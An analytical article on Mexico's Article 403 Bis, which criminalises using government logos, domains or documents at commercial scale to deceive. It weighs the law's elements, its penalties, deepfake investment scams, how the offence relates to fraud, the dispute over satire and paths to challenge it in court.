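### What Article 403 Bis punishes

Arellano quotes the article in full, as it stood when the deputies voted. Prosecutors would have to prove each of these elements:

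- The person used, reproduced, imitated or incorporated official material, in any medium.
- They did so at commercial scale.
- The material was the institutional graphic identity of a public body, an internet domain or an official document. Institutional graphic identity means the logos, emblems and visual style by which people recognise the body, which can be federal, state or municipal.
- The purpose was to mislead people about the official origin of a communication, document, platform, service, computer system or other act attributable to a public institution.
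- The person intended to commit an unlawful act.

The article does not mention AI, a face or a voice. Press summaries of the published decree describe the same protected material, but some change or omit other elements. Plaza de Armas leaves out commercial scale. Cuarto Poder refers to use "for commercial purposes", which is a different test because a small trader can have a commercial purpose without operating at commercial scale.

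Because the article's wording does not mention AI, it can apply to a forged Pemex contract as easily as to a video, and it will not become obsolete when scammers change software. It also covers the websites behind the videos, some of which imitate a government portal. A prosecutor could therefore have a case over the website even if the video showed no official emblem.

The penalty is one to five years in prison and a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 UMA. Cuarto Poder puts the maximum fine at 1.17 million pesos, which implies a UMA of about 117 pesos and a minimum of about 117,000 pesos. The maximum is 234 times the 5,000 pesos that one Facebook deepfake of Sheinbaum asked viewers to invest.

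The prison term is short by the standards of the same decree:

| Offence in the decree | Prison term |
|---|---|
| Using official identity at commercial scale to deceive | 1 to 5 years |
| Selling counterfeit branded goods to consumers in public places, at commercial scale | 2 to 6 years |
| Selling the education ministry's free textbooks | 3 to 7 years |
| Distributing a work without permission before its official release | 4 to 10 years |

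Someone who imitates a ministry to defraud the public therefore faces less prison time under Article 403 Bis than someone who sells schoolbooks that are meant to be free. A prosecutor can also charge a successful scammer with fraud, which makes the difference less odd.

### How large is commercial scale?

Before the reform, many intellectual property crimes required that the offender seek a profit. Congress replaced that test with commercial scale. Terrazas explains that the new test also covers conduct that significantly harms a rights holder's market position, even if the offender gains no direct financial benefit.

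Cuarto Poder's *Nuevos rumbos para la piratería y la falsificación*, a newspaper column written before the Chamber's vote, described a threshold of about 20,000 pesos in impact, below which counterfeiting or piracy would generally be an administrative offence rather than a crime. Authorities could add up repeated acts over as many as 90 days. The columnist feared that street traders would keep their stock below 20,000 pesos, and doubted that the state could track three months of their sales.

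In the January 2024 investment scam, the deepfake of Sheinbaum asked for 4,000 pesos, so five such payments within 90 days would reach that amount if the courts count the victims' losses. Investigators would still have to connect the payments to the same operation, which is difficult when the money passes through several accounts.

How the commercial-scale threshold applies is less clear when nobody has paid. The offence concerns public trust but sits in a law written for brands, and a ministry has no market position to protect, unlike a company that loses sales to counterfeits. Courts will have to decide whether a scam that has spent heavily on advertising but has not yet taken any money meets the threshold.

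The commercial-scale requirement may also fail to protect professional satirists. Most people who share memes earn nothing from them, but a professional comedian with a popular channel could earn 20,000 pesos in 90 days, or about 222 pesos a day. If courts counted that income, the comedian would be protected only by the article's requirements of deception and unlawful intent.

### Three examples

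Three cases to compare are a deepfake in which Sheinbaum sells shares in Pemex with a government logo beside her, the same deepfake without the logo, and an obvious joke about the government that includes its logo.

| Question | Clone with a logo | Clone without a logo | Meme with a logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it use protected official material? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it at commercial scale? | Yes, if the sums are large enough | Yes, if the sums are large enough | Usually not |
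| Is it meant to deceive people about official origin? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the maker intend an unlawful act? | Yes, fraud | Yes, fraud | No |
| Is it an offence under Article 403 Bis? | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Could the existing offence of fraud apply? | Yes | Yes | No |

A deepfake of the president without a government logo could do as much harm as one with it. Viewers trust the video because they think she is speaking, and many would not notice whether a logo was on the screen. But a prosecutor could not easily treat her face as part of the government's graphic identity. Mexico's Constitution forbids courts to impose criminal penalties by analogy, so the conduct must fit the offence exactly.

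This gap may be smaller in practice than the example suggests. Scammers mostly alter genuine footage, and footage from the mañanera usually shows government branding behind the president, so a scammer who used it would also be reproducing the official identity. However, a scammer who knew the law could crop or blur the background, or generate a plain office instead.

The fake social media profiles of Hugo Aguilar, the president of the Supreme Court, raise the same difficulty. A copied photograph of him would probably not fall under Article 403 Bis, but a profile that also used the court's emblem to ask for deposits could.

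The meme is an easy case only because nobody would mistake it for an official message. A realistic government press release with an official logo would be a harder case if a satirical site published it as a joke and thousands of readers believed it. If the site earned enough from advertising, a prosecutor could argue that it operated at commercial scale and meant to mislead its readers. The site's best defence would be that it did not intend any unlawful act.

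That defence depends on how courts read the Spanish word "ilícito", which can mean a crime but also covers civil and administrative wrongs. If courts read it broadly, an official might argue that a satirist intended to damage a reputation unlawfully, whereas a narrow reading would require the prosecutor to prove intent to commit a crime such as fraud. Congress could have avoided the doubt by using "delito", the ordinary legal word for a crime.

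### Was this conduct already a crime?

Sheinbaum defended the reform in statements on 1 and 12 October. She said that it punishes fraud that uses her cloned image and voice, and that such fraud had not previously been a crime. GlobalMedia reported that she also rejected the nickname "ley antimemes".

Her description fits many of the scams but not the wording of the article, which does not cover voice cloning without an official logo, domain or document. Using a cloned voice to sell Pemex shares can be part of the offence if the video also contains official branding.

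The Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Código Penal Federal* (1931) already covered fraud by any means, including a deepfake. The claim about the earlier law is therefore wrong if it means that scammers could legally use Sheinbaum's image to take people's money. If the victim does not pay, prosecutors may still be able to charge attempted fraud.

Her claim is more defensible if it means only that no existing offence was written specifically for cloning the president's face and voice to sell investments, though Article 403 Bis was not written specifically for that either.

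To prove fraud, prosecutors normally need a victim who lost money, and many victims never report their losses. Under the new offence in Article 403 Bis, prosecutors can build the case around the fake official material and what the scammer intended to do with it. A government body whose logo appears in an advertisement can also supply evidence that the material is false. Prosecutors could therefore intervene earlier, although the uncertainty over commercial scale may limit this benefit.

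It may also bring in a different prosecutor. State authorities handle much ordinary fraud, while the federal prosecutor's office investigates offences under the industrial property law. A single federal investigation could suit a campaign that collects small payments from people in many states, if the office has the staff and interest to pursue it.

### The dispute over satire

On 23 September, Ricardo Anaya, a PAN senator and former presidential candidate, warned that the reform would punish parodies with prison (Rodríguez Catarino, 2026, *Ricardo Anaya alerta por "Ley Antimemes" que impondría cárcel por parodias*). The committees were changing the proposed article at the time, so his warning may fit the earlier wording better than the final one.

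The criticism continued after the change. *Senado aprueba la “Ley Antimemes”; Morena niega freno a memear* (Figueroa, 2026) carried a summary saying that the reform imposes prison on anyone who makes parodies using the federal government's graphic identity. That summary omits commercial scale, deception and unlawful intent. Under the final wording, using a logo in a parody is not enough for a conviction.

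In the Chamber, the opposition argued that the reform criminalises parody and political satire and inhibits free expression. The second claim is more persuasive because it does not depend on anyone going to prison. A cartoonist who receives a summons has to pay a lawyer even if a judge later dismisses the case, and others may drop a joke to avoid the same trouble. Critics also have reason to worry about how officials would use a new offence, because the government's lists of hostile accounts included well-known journalists.

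Vanguardia's *¿Existe la ‘Ley Antimemes’?* (2026) reported on 1 October that Luisa María Alcalde, the president's legal counsel, had responded to critics at the mañanera. She said that Article 403 Bis is meant to combat digital fraud, not to ban humour, cartoons or political satire. Two weeks later, Marcelo Ebrard, the economy secretary, defended the reform more broadly, as protection for both institutions and brands, according to Castellanos's *Marcelo Ebrard defiende “ley antimemes” para protección de instituciones y marcas* (2026).

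Alcalde is right about ordinary memes, since they do not try to pass as official messages or help anyone commit an unlawful act. But her assurance does not bind a future prosecutor. Cuarto Poder reported after publication that the authorities consider criticism, satire and memes to be outside the offence. The legal provision contains no such exception, so a satirist would have to argue that the elements of the crime are missing.

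Oliver Galindo, an intellectual property specialist, thinks Congress should have put protection for parody in the law. In *Dos líneas que faltaron* (2026), he argues that parody lets people strip the powerful of their aura of authority and convey messages that ordinary citizens would otherwise find hard to follow. He points to Resolution Q298, which the International Association for the Protection of Intellectual Property (AIPPI) adopted in Hamburg on 10 October. In it, experts from 45 jurisdictions, including Mexico, urged countries to protect parody against trademark claims.

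The resolution strengthens the case for an exception for parody. If parody deserves protection when a company sues over its brand, it deserves at least as much when the state can imprison someone over a ministry's logo. But the resolution does not settle the Mexican question, because it concerns trademark claims rather than a criminal offence that requires deception.

Galindo also objects that Article 403 Bis fits neither the spirit of the reform nor the purpose of the industrial property law. Brands help customers distinguish one seller's goods from another's, while a government emblem marks a message as carrying public authority. Fraudulent use of that emblem can deserve punishment, but the Criminal Code would have been a more natural place for the provision.

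Congress could exempt parody, criticism and journalism unless the person uses the material to obtain money, property or personal data by deception. The government could object that scammers would use the exception as an excuse by labeling their fakes as satire, but this wording would prevent that. A Pemex investment video would remain a crime however its makers labeled it.

### Challenging the law in court

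The Constitution allows 33% of the members of either chamber to ask the Supreme Court to strike down a federal law within 30 days of its publication, which for this reform means by mid-December 2026. Such a challenge would need the signatures of 165 of the 500 deputies or 43 of the 128 senators. The 119 deputies and 34 senators who voted against the reform are too few to bring one on their own.

The National Human Rights Commission can also bring this kind of case. Individuals can seek an amparo, a court order that protects a person's constitutional rights, but a successful one would shield only the person who brought it. If a comedian won, other comedians would still face the same uncertainty about the article.
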